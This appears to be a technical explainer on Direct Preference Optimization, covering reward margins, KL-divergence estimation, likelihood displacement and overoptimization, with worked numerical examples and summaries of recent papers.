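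In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a given target policy $\pi^*$ to the source of rejected responses that would lead DPO to it, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model. That source's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{-\beta h^*(x,y)}$, where $h^*(x,y)$ is the response's log-ratio under the target policy.

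For target probabilities of 0.36 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.60 for C at β = 0.5, the rejected source should produce A about 12% of the time, B 37% and C 50%. The reference produces A and B equally often, so B appears more often among the rejected responses than among the chosen. The ideal margin of A over B is 1.10, as before. In simulations with data built this way, Won and colleagues found that DPO converged to the target policy.

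### Derivation for small movements

When the policy is close to the reference, the squared difference gives an estimate of both forward and reverse KL. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so the average of $e^{h_\theta}$ over reference samples is exactly 1. For small log-ratios, $e^{h_\theta}$ is about $1 + h_\theta + h_\theta^2/2$, so the average log-ratio is about minus half the average squared log-ratio. Forward KL is the negative of the average log-ratio, so it is about half the average squared log-ratio. The same expansion gives the same value for reverse KL.

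For two independent samples, the average squared difference is twice the variance of the log-ratio, and near the reference that variance is almost equal to the average squared log-ratio. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{4\beta^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't matter which response the annotator chose. The two samples may be the same response. The table checks the formula on three policies, each compared with a reference of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60.

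| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Quarter of mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.18, 0.60 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.28, 0.12, 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 0.36, 0.04, 0.60 | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.273 |

In the last row, the formula gives almost twice the reverse KL.

The squared difference also explains how DPO restrains the policy at the start of training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, expand the losses of DPO and similar methods around a margin of zero. For DPO, the result is

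$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

In the small-margin expansion of the DPO loss, the middle term rewards a larger margin, while the last term pulls margins of either sign back towards zero. If the pairs are independent samples from the reference model, the last term averages about $\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}/2$. Lowering the loss then means raising the average log-ratio difference minus β times the KL, which has the same form as the RLHF objective. The expansion fails for large margins, where the true loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows.

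Far from the reference, the squared difference matches reverse KL only if the pairs come from the current policy. With those samples held fixed, a quarter of the mean squared difference has the same gradient as reverse KL at any distance. (Tang and colleagues use a factor of a half instead of a quarter, which is correct for the squared log-ratio of one response.) DPO applies its squared term to the responses in a fixed dataset, so the term can stop matching reverse KL as the policy moves.

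Reverse KL and the squared difference separated when Tang and colleagues trained summarization models on an existing dataset and tracked both. With a large β they rose together, but with a small β the relationship became erratic. Even where they rose together, KL ran from about 0.3 to 30 nats while half the mean squared difference ran from about 0.03 to 3. The small-movement formula implies that KL should be half the second quantity, but it was roughly ten times that quantity. The formula assumes a small movement and samples from the reference model. A KL of 30 nats is not small, and the summaries probably weren't sampled from the reference model.

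### How β converts confidence into distance

The margin is β times the log-ratio difference, so β determines how far the policy must move to reach a given level of confidence. An implied preference probability of 95% requires a margin of 2.94 at any β. For each β, the table shows how far the policy must move to reach that margin and the preference probability implied by a movement of 20 nats.

| β | Log-ratio difference for a 95% preference | Change in the odds | Implied preference after a difference of 20 nats |
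|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 nats | × 361 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 29 nats | × 6 trillion | 88% |
| 0.01 | 294 nats | × about $10^{128}$ | 55% |

Margins from runs with different β therefore can't be compared directly as distances. A run at β = 0.01 with an average margin of 0.5 has an average log-ratio difference of 50 nats, while a run at β = 0.5 with an average margin of 3 has an average difference of 6 nats. Dividing each margin by β puts them on the same scale, but they are comparable only if the pairs also came from the same sources.

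In RLHF, β also limits the total distance from the reference. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimal policy's reverse KL is at most 2R/β. The optimal policy does at least as well on the full objective as the reference, which has no KL penalty. The optimal policy's penalty, β times the KL, therefore can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most 2R. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. DPO has no such limit because its implicit rewards are unbounded. A larger β tends to keep DPO policies closer to the reference, as Tang and colleagues found, but the distance also depends on how long training lasts.

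### Estimating reverse KL by sampling

Computing reverse KL exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy to a set of held-out prompts, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens.
2. Compute each response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference.
3. Subtract the second from the first and average the results.

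The average log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence and requires no preference labels. But individual log-ratios vary widely, so with few samples the estimate can be negative, although KL divergence never is.

Schulman proposed a variant in 2020 that many RLHF libraries now use. It replaces each log-ratio $h$ with $h + e^{-h} - 1$, which is never negative. The added part, $e^{-h} - 1$, averages zero over samples from the policy, so the expected value is still the reverse KL. The variant gives 1.14 for a response with a log-ratio of 2. It gives about 485 million for a response with a log-ratio of −20, which is far more probable under the reference model than under the policy, so a few such responses can dominate the average.

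Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the probabilities of every possible next token, while the simple method uses only those of the sampled token. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, then add up the results. Their estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than the simple one.

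They compared the methods on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 sampled responses per prompt. The table gives the estimates from one response per prompt, averaged over the prompts.

| Method | Estimated reverse KL (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Schulman's variant | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

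The token-by-token method cuts the variance by about half, so using it reduces the variance roughly as much as doubling the number of samples. Schulman's variant is unbiased in theory, but its estimate is low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The model is small and old by current standards, but the token-by-token method's guarantees don't depend on the model.

In the original DPO experiments on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues also summed the KL divergences over tokens on test prompts after every 100 training steps, in runs with β between 0.05 and 5.

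### Why a fixed dataset cannot supply reverse KL

The responses in a preference dataset come from another model or an earlier version of the policy, so averaging the current log-ratios over them doesn't give reverse KL. Reweighting can correct for this in principle. Amini and colleagues give the formula for samples from an older version of the policy, which multiplies each log-ratio by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

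For a public preference dataset, the source's probabilities are usually unknown. Even when they are known, reweighting can't recover responses missing from the data. Suppose the reference model writes A and B with probability one half each, apart from a $10^{-20}$ chance of writing C. After training, the policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. A million responses from the reference would almost certainly not include C. On those responses, every log-ratio is −0.105, the margin between A and B is zero, and the estimated forward KL is 0.105 nats, which is correct. But the reverse KL is 4.28 nats, nearly all of it from C. Ten or twenty samples from the policy would probably include C and reveal the problem.

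Song and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where the reference model gives some response zero probability, a DPO policy can match the true rewards on the reference model's responses with arbitrarily small error and still have infinite reverse KL from the reference model. Language models give every response some probability, so their KL is finite, but it can be very large.

Their proposed remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a penalty for reverse KL. It estimates the reverse KL from new responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels. In one experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced reverse KL from 45 to 27 nats.

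Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also take preference information from fixed pairs and use unlabelled responses from the current policy to control the reverse KL. They note that limiting reverse KL doesn't guarantee that the preference data cover what the policy writes. The policy in the example would satisfy a limit of 5 nats, yet one in ten of its responses would be C, which no annotator has compared with another response.

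## How one margin can hide different movements of probability

A reward margin compares two responses, but training also changes the probabilities of all other responses. Policies with the same margin can therefore be at very different distances from the reference model.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, an annotator chose A over B, and β is 0.5. Suppose there is also an odd response D, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million.

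| What training does | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C | D | Margin | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves probability from B to A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.000001 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Moves probability from A and B to C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| Gives C almost everything | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
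| Replaces C with D | 0.36 | 0.04 | almost 0 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 8.1 |
| Cuts A and B equally | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.49 |

Four of these policies make A nine times as likely as B. Each has a margin of 1.10, an implied preference probability of 75% and a DPO loss of 0.29. When C has almost all the probability, A, the chosen response, is 222 times less likely than under the reference model, yet the loss is the same as when A gains all the probability that B loses.

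Moving probability to C can't produce a large reverse KL, because the reference already generates C 60% of the time. Even a policy that generated only C would have a reverse KL of 0.51 nats. Moving the same probability to D produces a much larger reverse KL, because D's log-ratio is then 13.3 nats and the policy generates D in 60% of its responses. If D's log-probability under the reference were −100, which is ordinary for a response of a few hundred tokens, the reverse KL would be about 60 nats.

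In the last row, A and B each become 100 times less likely, but the margin stays at zero. An unchanged margin therefore does not prove that the policy has stayed the same.

Each of these policies is optimal for some set of rewards. The one that moves probability from B to A implies that 57% of annotators would prefer A to C, while the one that gives C almost all the probability implies that only 5% would. Comparing only A with B can't show which policy is right.

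### Why the loss cannot choose between these policies

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to state the general problem. If we put the log-ratios of all responses in a vector $h$, each comparison becomes a row with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for everything else. With four responses, the comparison of A with B is the row (1, −1, 0, 0), and multiplying it by $h$ gives the log-ratio of A minus that of B. If we stack the rows for the whole dataset into a matrix $Q$, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through $\beta Q h$.

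If a list of changes $u$ satisfies $Qu = 0$, adding $u$ to the log-ratios leaves every margin and the loss unchanged. The set of all such lists is the null space of $Q$. In the example, subtracting 5.99 nats from the log-ratios of both A and B reduces their probabilities from 0.36 and 0.04 to 0.0009 and 0.0001. Because the probabilities must sum to one, C and D gain what A and B lose, and the loss is the same however that gain is split between them. For a real dataset, $Q$ has perhaps a few hundred thousand rows but a column for every possible response to every prompt, so the null space is enormous.

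Their simplest case has three responses and two contradictory labels, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ once and $y_2$ preferred to $y_1$ once. Nobody compared $y_3$ with anything. If the reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the best margin is zero. A policy can achieve this by giving $y_1$ and $y_2$ probability one half each, or by giving $y_3$ nearly all the probability and splitting the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The degenerate optima that Fisch and colleagues described have infinite margins, but here the best margin is finite and the policy is still undetermined. Collecting more labels for the same pairs would fix overconfidence but leave the policy undetermined.

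The argument assumes that every response's probability can vary freely. A neural network shares its parameters across responses, so it can't reach every policy in the null space. Gradient descent from the reference also ends at only one minimum. The algebra therefore shows which policies the loss allows, but not which one training will produce.

Rafailov and colleagues ran training on a toy version of text generation. At each step the model picks one of three actions, as a language model picks a token, and a complete path through the resulting tree represents a response. The dataset was a single preference between two paths. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on the chosen path and then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method with a different loss. Under all three methods, the probabilities of both paths in the pair fell, and some paths outside the data ended up with substantial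 probability. We can't infer from one comparison in a toy setting how often language models do the same, but the experiment does show that ordinary training can produce such policies without anyone constructing them by hand.

### The coverage condition

Song and colleagues ask what conditions the data must meet for DPO to avoid this. Their proof that DPO's reverse KL can be infinite uses a construction that fits the running example. If the implicit rewards of A, B and C each fall by 0.01, all margins among the three stay exactly right, and each reward is off by only 0.01. But at β = 0.5, the three probabilities shrink by 2%. If the lost probability goes to D, the reverse KL rises by about 0.2 nats, or becomes infinite if the reference model gives D zero probability.

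The condition that rules this out is global coverage. It requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy the training could produce and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

If this condition holds and the training pairs come from the reference, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference's responses. With only A, B and C, no policy can make a response more than five times as likely as the reference does, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 5 and a small reward error guarantees a good policy. Adding D raises $C_{\text{glo}}$ to a million. If a language model gives some response a log-probability of −100, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $e^{100}$, so the condition still holds but the bound is too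 loose to be useful.

RLHF needs a weaker coverage condition than DPO. Bounded reward scores limit the reverse KL between RLHF's optimal policy and the reference model, so coverage has to hold only for policies within that limit. Song and colleagues call this local coverage. It is still an assumption, because reverse KL is an average of log-ratios under the policy, and a response with small probability under the policy can have a huge log-ratio without adding much to that average.

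Unlabelled samples from the current policy partly solve the problem, because they show shifts in probability that the pairs can't, such as the replacement of C with D. A reverse KL penalty estimated from these samples makes the choice among policies with the same margin less arbitrary. The policy with the lowest reverse KL at a margin of 1.10 has probabilities of about 0.28, 0.03 and 0.68 for A, B and C.

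The experiments with HyPO, which adds this penalty to DPO, are consistent with this at the larger of two model sizes. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts, adding the penalty lowered reverse KL from 69 nats to 49 and raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one from 44.4% to 50.5%. However, the penalty discourages good departures from the reference as well as bad ones, so it would push the policy away from D even if D were a better answer than anything the reference usually produces.

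### When the chosen response loses probability

In two of the policies with a margin of 1.10, the chosen response is less likely than it was before training. This also happens in real training runs, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall while the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

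Earlier researchers attributed drops in the chosen response's probability to complications such as limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between many training examples. Razin and colleagues removed nearly all of these complications. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt at a time, with two one-token answers. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

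| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Llama's shift in probability from "Yes" to the lower-case "yes" is harmless. The shift in OLMo is harmful, because training it to say "No" rather than "Never" made it give the opposite answer, "Yes". The pattern also appeared with IPO and in models that had not gone through the fine-tuning step.

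### Why similar responses cause it

A language model scores each next token by multiplying the prompt's hidden representation, $\mathbf{h}$, with that token's output weights. To raise the chosen token relative to the rejected one, DPO moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_w - \mathbf{W}_l$, where $\mathbf{W}_w$ and $\mathbf{W}_l$ are the output weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. The subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common. If both tokens mean "no", the direction contains little of that meaning, and the score of any token whose weights lie along it rises.

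Made-up weights with two components show the effect. Let "Yes" have weights (2, 1), "No" (−2, 1) and "Never" (−3, 0), where the first component stands for agreement. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "No" is the less emphatic refusal. Start at $\mathbf{h}$ = (−1, 4) and move along that direction, leaving the output weights alone:

| Steps | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Margin at β = 0.5 |
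|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 93.6% | 4.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.002% | 2 |

The margin rises steadily. After two steps, the implied probability that an annotator prefers "No" to "Never" is 88%, but the policy now answers "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every token position matter as well. Training pushes the rejected response's log-probability down, and the push carries over to the chosen response to the extent that their representations point the same way. Training also pushes the chosen response up directly. Razin and colleagues compare the two pushes with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

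$$\mathrm{CHES} = \mathbf{s}_w \cdot \mathbf{s}_l - \|\mathbf{s}_w\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{s}_w$ and $\mathbf{s}_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose $\mathbf{s}_w$ is (3, 1). A similar rejected response with a sum of (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, and an unrelated one with a sum of (1, −3) gives 0 − 10 = −10. The higher the score, the more the chosen response should lose.

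The score is an approximation. Its derivation treats hidden representations as numbers that training can adjust freely and sets to 1 a group of coefficients that are mostly positive in practice, so the experimental test matters more than the proof. For each model, Razin and colleagues took five subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, and trained on each separately. The subsets' order by score exactly matched their order by change in the log-probability of chosen responses, which fell most in the highest-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict the fall. One counts the edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compares their final hidden representations.

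Length affects the score too. For Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the products between hidden representations were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Doubling the similar response in the example to (8, 2) raises the score from 3 to 16. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### Training to refuse that produced compliance

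The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already tuned to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

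After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so this wasn't a trade of safety for usefulness. A poor match between data and model can't explain the drops either, because each model wrote its own training responses.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. In such a pair, DPO has to make one refusal less likely, and much of the content it makes less likely appears in both. The labels on these pairs also carried almost no information about safety, and choosing the winners at random gave similar results. Training on a single label for a near tie is therefore harmful because it increases the margin without justification and makes both answers less likely.

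Filtering by CHES score fixed the problem. Razin and colleagues normalized the score for length, since the raw score depends on it, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on them raised refusal rates above their starting point, and by more than training on the full dataset with an extra loss term that rewards the chosen responses directly. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again.

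These were small models from 2024, and the dataset had an unusually large number of near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO usually improves results. But when a model already shows a behaviour most of the time, pairs sampled to strengthen that behaviour will tend to show it in both responses.

Throwing away at least 85% of the data is also a serious drawback. In their 2026 paper on preference alignment without gradients, Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the policy, checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities fails this check however much it raises the margin.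 They apply ComPO to pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. This criterion differs from a high CHES score, so the two methods don't necessarily select the same pairs.

### A falling total for both responses

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, which exaggerates the effects of the loss. Both log-probabilities fell, the rejected one faster. The combined probability declined throughout the run, so other responses must have gained the probability that these two lost.

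Their explanation is that the logarithm is steepest near zero. When A has probability 0.36 and B has 0.04, taking 0.01 from B raises the log-ratio difference by 0.29 nats, while giving 0.01 to A raises it by only 0.03. Lowering B's probability therefore reduces the loss more than raising A's by the same amount. But an optimizer changes parameters and doesn't control probabilities directly. If each response had its own adjustable score and the data held one pair, DPO would raise A's score and lower B's by equal amounts, and A's probability would rise at every step. From the reference in the example, such training would reach a margin of 1.10 with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. Steepness alone therefore doesn't make the chosen response's probability fall. The shared representations that Razin and colleagues describe are a better explanation.

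A single long response may have a log-probability of −100, so a fall in the probability of two such responses is far too small to notice in the policy's output. The fall matters only if it extends to the many similar responses the policy might produce. Cho and colleagues think it probably does, and it did in the refusal experiment.

Their remedy, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. In the margin, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

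$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Even if the policy never writes the rejected response, the mixture still gives it $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference's probability. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, lowering the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.35 to the margin, and the rest of the margin has to come from raising the chosen response. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that as long as the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. In the example, A couldn't fall below 0.10, which excludes both policies that move A's probability to C. The bound doesn't exclude the policy that replaces C with D, because that policy raises A's probability.

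A policy can also move far from its reference while the chosen responses remain probable. In the same experiment, adding a term that directly rewards the chosen responses drove their probability towards 100%, and the KL divergence from the reference became large. BDPO raised the probability of the chosen responses too, but its policy stayed much closer to the reference.

### When the fall is expected, and when it helps

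Defenders of DPO can reasonably reply that the log-ratio of chosen responses should be expected to fall. If the reference was fine-tuned on these responses, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL, so Rafailov and colleagues expect it to fall as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction. It may also have little room to rise, since a token that starts at 99% probability can gain at most about 0.01 nats but can lose any amount.

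Their summarization runs partly support the reply. On held-out data, win rates improved at first as the chosen responses lost probability, then declined once the drop passed a threshold. But the reply explains only why the average falls, and a developer needs to know which responses gained probability. The average can fall by the same amount whether the model has shifted to harmless rewordings or stopped refusing. The reply also can't explain displacement in the models that Razin and colleagues trained without any fine-tuning on the chosen tokens.

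A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes right, because the best response isn't in the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses on a line, the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose their true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) The data compare only the first two, and annotators prefer the second. If the policy's scores must be linear in position, fitting the 4.5-point gap between the first two responses also places the third 4.5 points above the second. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the probability of the chosen response falls from 33% to 1.1%, and that of the third rises to 98.9%.

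The policy in that example extrapolated correctly because the true rewards followed the same line. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, DPO likewise raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the probabilities of the chosen responses fell. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, the policy could not distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones, and unseen responses gained probability on average regardless of their rewards.

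Won and colleagues offer a different account of when displacement helps. They divide the trained policy's probability for each response by the reference model's, then rescale the ratios to sum to one. This gives the differential information distribution, which is highest where training raised probability by the largest factor. If this distribution is more spread out than the reference, training tends to smooth the policy by moving probability from its most likely answers to many others. Chosen responses are often among those most likely answers, so they lose probability.

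Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 50%, the rejected one 30% and ten other responses 2% each. After training, the chosen response has 30%, the rejected one 10% and the others 6% each. The odds of chosen over rejected have risen from about 1.7 to 3, but the chosen response has lost two fifths of its probability to the ten other responses. Spreading probability this way may be desirable for open-ended requests, which have many good answers, and undesirable for a factual question with only one correct answer.

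To test this, Won and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on instruction data with ordinary DPO and with a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of the chosen responses while holding that of the rejected ones steady or lowering it. On one dataset, DPO scored between 25.4% and 30.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, depending on β, while DPO-PG scored 24.0%. DPO-PG did better on eight question-answering benchmarks. These results fit the theory but support it only weakly. On the other dataset, DPO-PG beat DPO on Arena-Hard at one value of β. The entropy estimates, which measure how spread out the distributions are, were also noisy, and Won and colleagues flag one as a possible outlier. The two methods also differ in ways other than how much they smooth.

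A chosen response can lose probability through smoothing, but also when the policy concentrates on another response. In the running example, when C takes almost all the probability, A's log-probability falls by 5.4 nats and the policy becomes far more concentrated than the reference. So a developer who sees the chosen reward fall can't assume that the policy has become more varied.

### Reading the chosen and rejected rewards together

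The average chosen and rejected rewards in a training log narrow down how probability moved more than the margin does. Their sum can't be positive on new pairs generated by the reference model, except through sampling error, because of its link to forward KL.

In the Thinking Machines log described earlier, both average rewards were positive, which breaks this rule. The reference probably didn't generate those responses, unless the model had already trained on those pairs. The policy may have been learning the dataset's general style along with the preference.

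The table assumes a positive margin in each case.

| Pattern in the log | What it permits one to infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | The chosen responses have become more likely than under the reference, and the rejected ones less likely. | Where the rest of the probability went. Two policies in the example share this pattern and the same rewards, with reverse KLs of 0.15 and 8.1 nats. |
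| Both down, rejected further | Responses outside the pairs have gained probability. Some fall is normal if the reference wrote the pairs or was fine-tuned on the chosen responses. | Whether the gains went to better answers, rewordings or answers with the opposite meaning. Only samples from the policy can show this. |
| Both up, chosen further | Responses outside the pairs have lost probability. On new pairs, the reference probably didn't write both responses. | Whether the policy has learned what annotators preferred or mostly the style that both responses share. |

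## What margins and divergence say about response quality

In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether growing margins during a DPO run mean that the model is writing better responses. They trained many policies, recorded their statistics and had another model judge their responses.

### The summarization experiments

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They then trained each model for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero when the margin reaches 1 and stays there. To measure quality, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between them and the summaries in the dataset.

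With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as reverse KL grew. When β was low, which let policies move far from the reference model, most runs reached their highest win rate about a quarter of the way through the epoch. After that, the win rate dropped while KL kept rising.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached higher KLs than the larger models at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO policies stayed closer to the reference than DPO policies, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline in quality. DPO and SLiC produced the same rise and fall with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH-RLHF.

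Overfitting to the training set can't explain the early peak, which comes a quarter of the way through the first epoch, after about 180 updates, when the model hasn't seen any pair twice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's overoptimization as this kind of overfitting, which may describe later epochs. Infinite target margins can't be the whole cause of overoptimization, because SLiC overoptimized about as much as DPO even though its loss stops decreasing once the margin reaches 1. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 already means a log-ratio difference of 100 nats.

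A low β also magnifies the effect of errors in the implicit reward. Suppose the reference model generates some poor response 1% of the time, and the implicit reward overrates it by one point relative to all others. The optimal policy for that reward generates it 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues describe a token-by-token version of this problem. In their account, the value of an unfinished response is a soft maximum over the values of its possible continuations, and it approaches the true maximum as β shrinks. One overrated continuation that never appeared in the data can raise the value of every step that leads to it. This explanation is their interpretation of the results, and they didn't test it separately.

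### Accuracy and loss do not predict the win rate

For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better. Since the loss mostly falls as margins on the dataset's pairs grow, this is also evidence against treating a growing margin as a sign of improvement.

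Accuracy and loss can fail to predict the win rate, partly because they depend on responses in the dataset, while the win rate depends on responses the policy writes. Policies with the same margins can write very different responses. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a similar finding by Zhang and Ranganath, that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that, for the same reason, validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training. Stopping at the lowest validation loss may improve calibration without finding the checkpoint that writes the best responses.

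Accuracy is still somewhat useful, since a model that ranks pairs at random has learned nothing about preferences. But among models that have learned something, a difference of a few points in accuracy doesn't show which one writes better responses.

The size of the margin matters if developers use the model's rewards for later reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proofs that policy gradient training is slow when rewards vary little between responses. Small margins therefore mean slow learning, and larger margins would speed it up whether the rewards were right or wrong.

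### A formula for the rise and fall

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to their win rates comes from research on RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimized policies against them. The score from the fixed "gold" model first rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

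$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each setup. The square root makes $d$ behave like a distance, because KL grows with the square of the log-ratios when they are small.

The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero and its value is $bd$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The table uses made-up constants and treats $R$ as a gain in win rate.

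| $a$ | $b$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 14 points | 55 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 20 | 18 points | 148 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 106 | 31 points | 786 |

Reducing $b$ from 0.04 to 0.03 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell smoothly as the trained reward model got larger, while $a$ hardly changed.

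They chose the formula because it fitted and extrapolated well, rather than deriving it from theory. They think it probably fails near the reference model, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ made the slope finite but the extrapolations substantially worse.

The DPO study used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fit about as well as the formula. The results therefore support using the square root more than they support the logarithm. The choice of curve affects predictions beyond the peak. A quadratic in KL loses the whole gain at twice the peak's KL, a quadratic in $d$ at four times, and the formula with the logarithm at 7.4 times.

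### The chosen reward shows the same pattern

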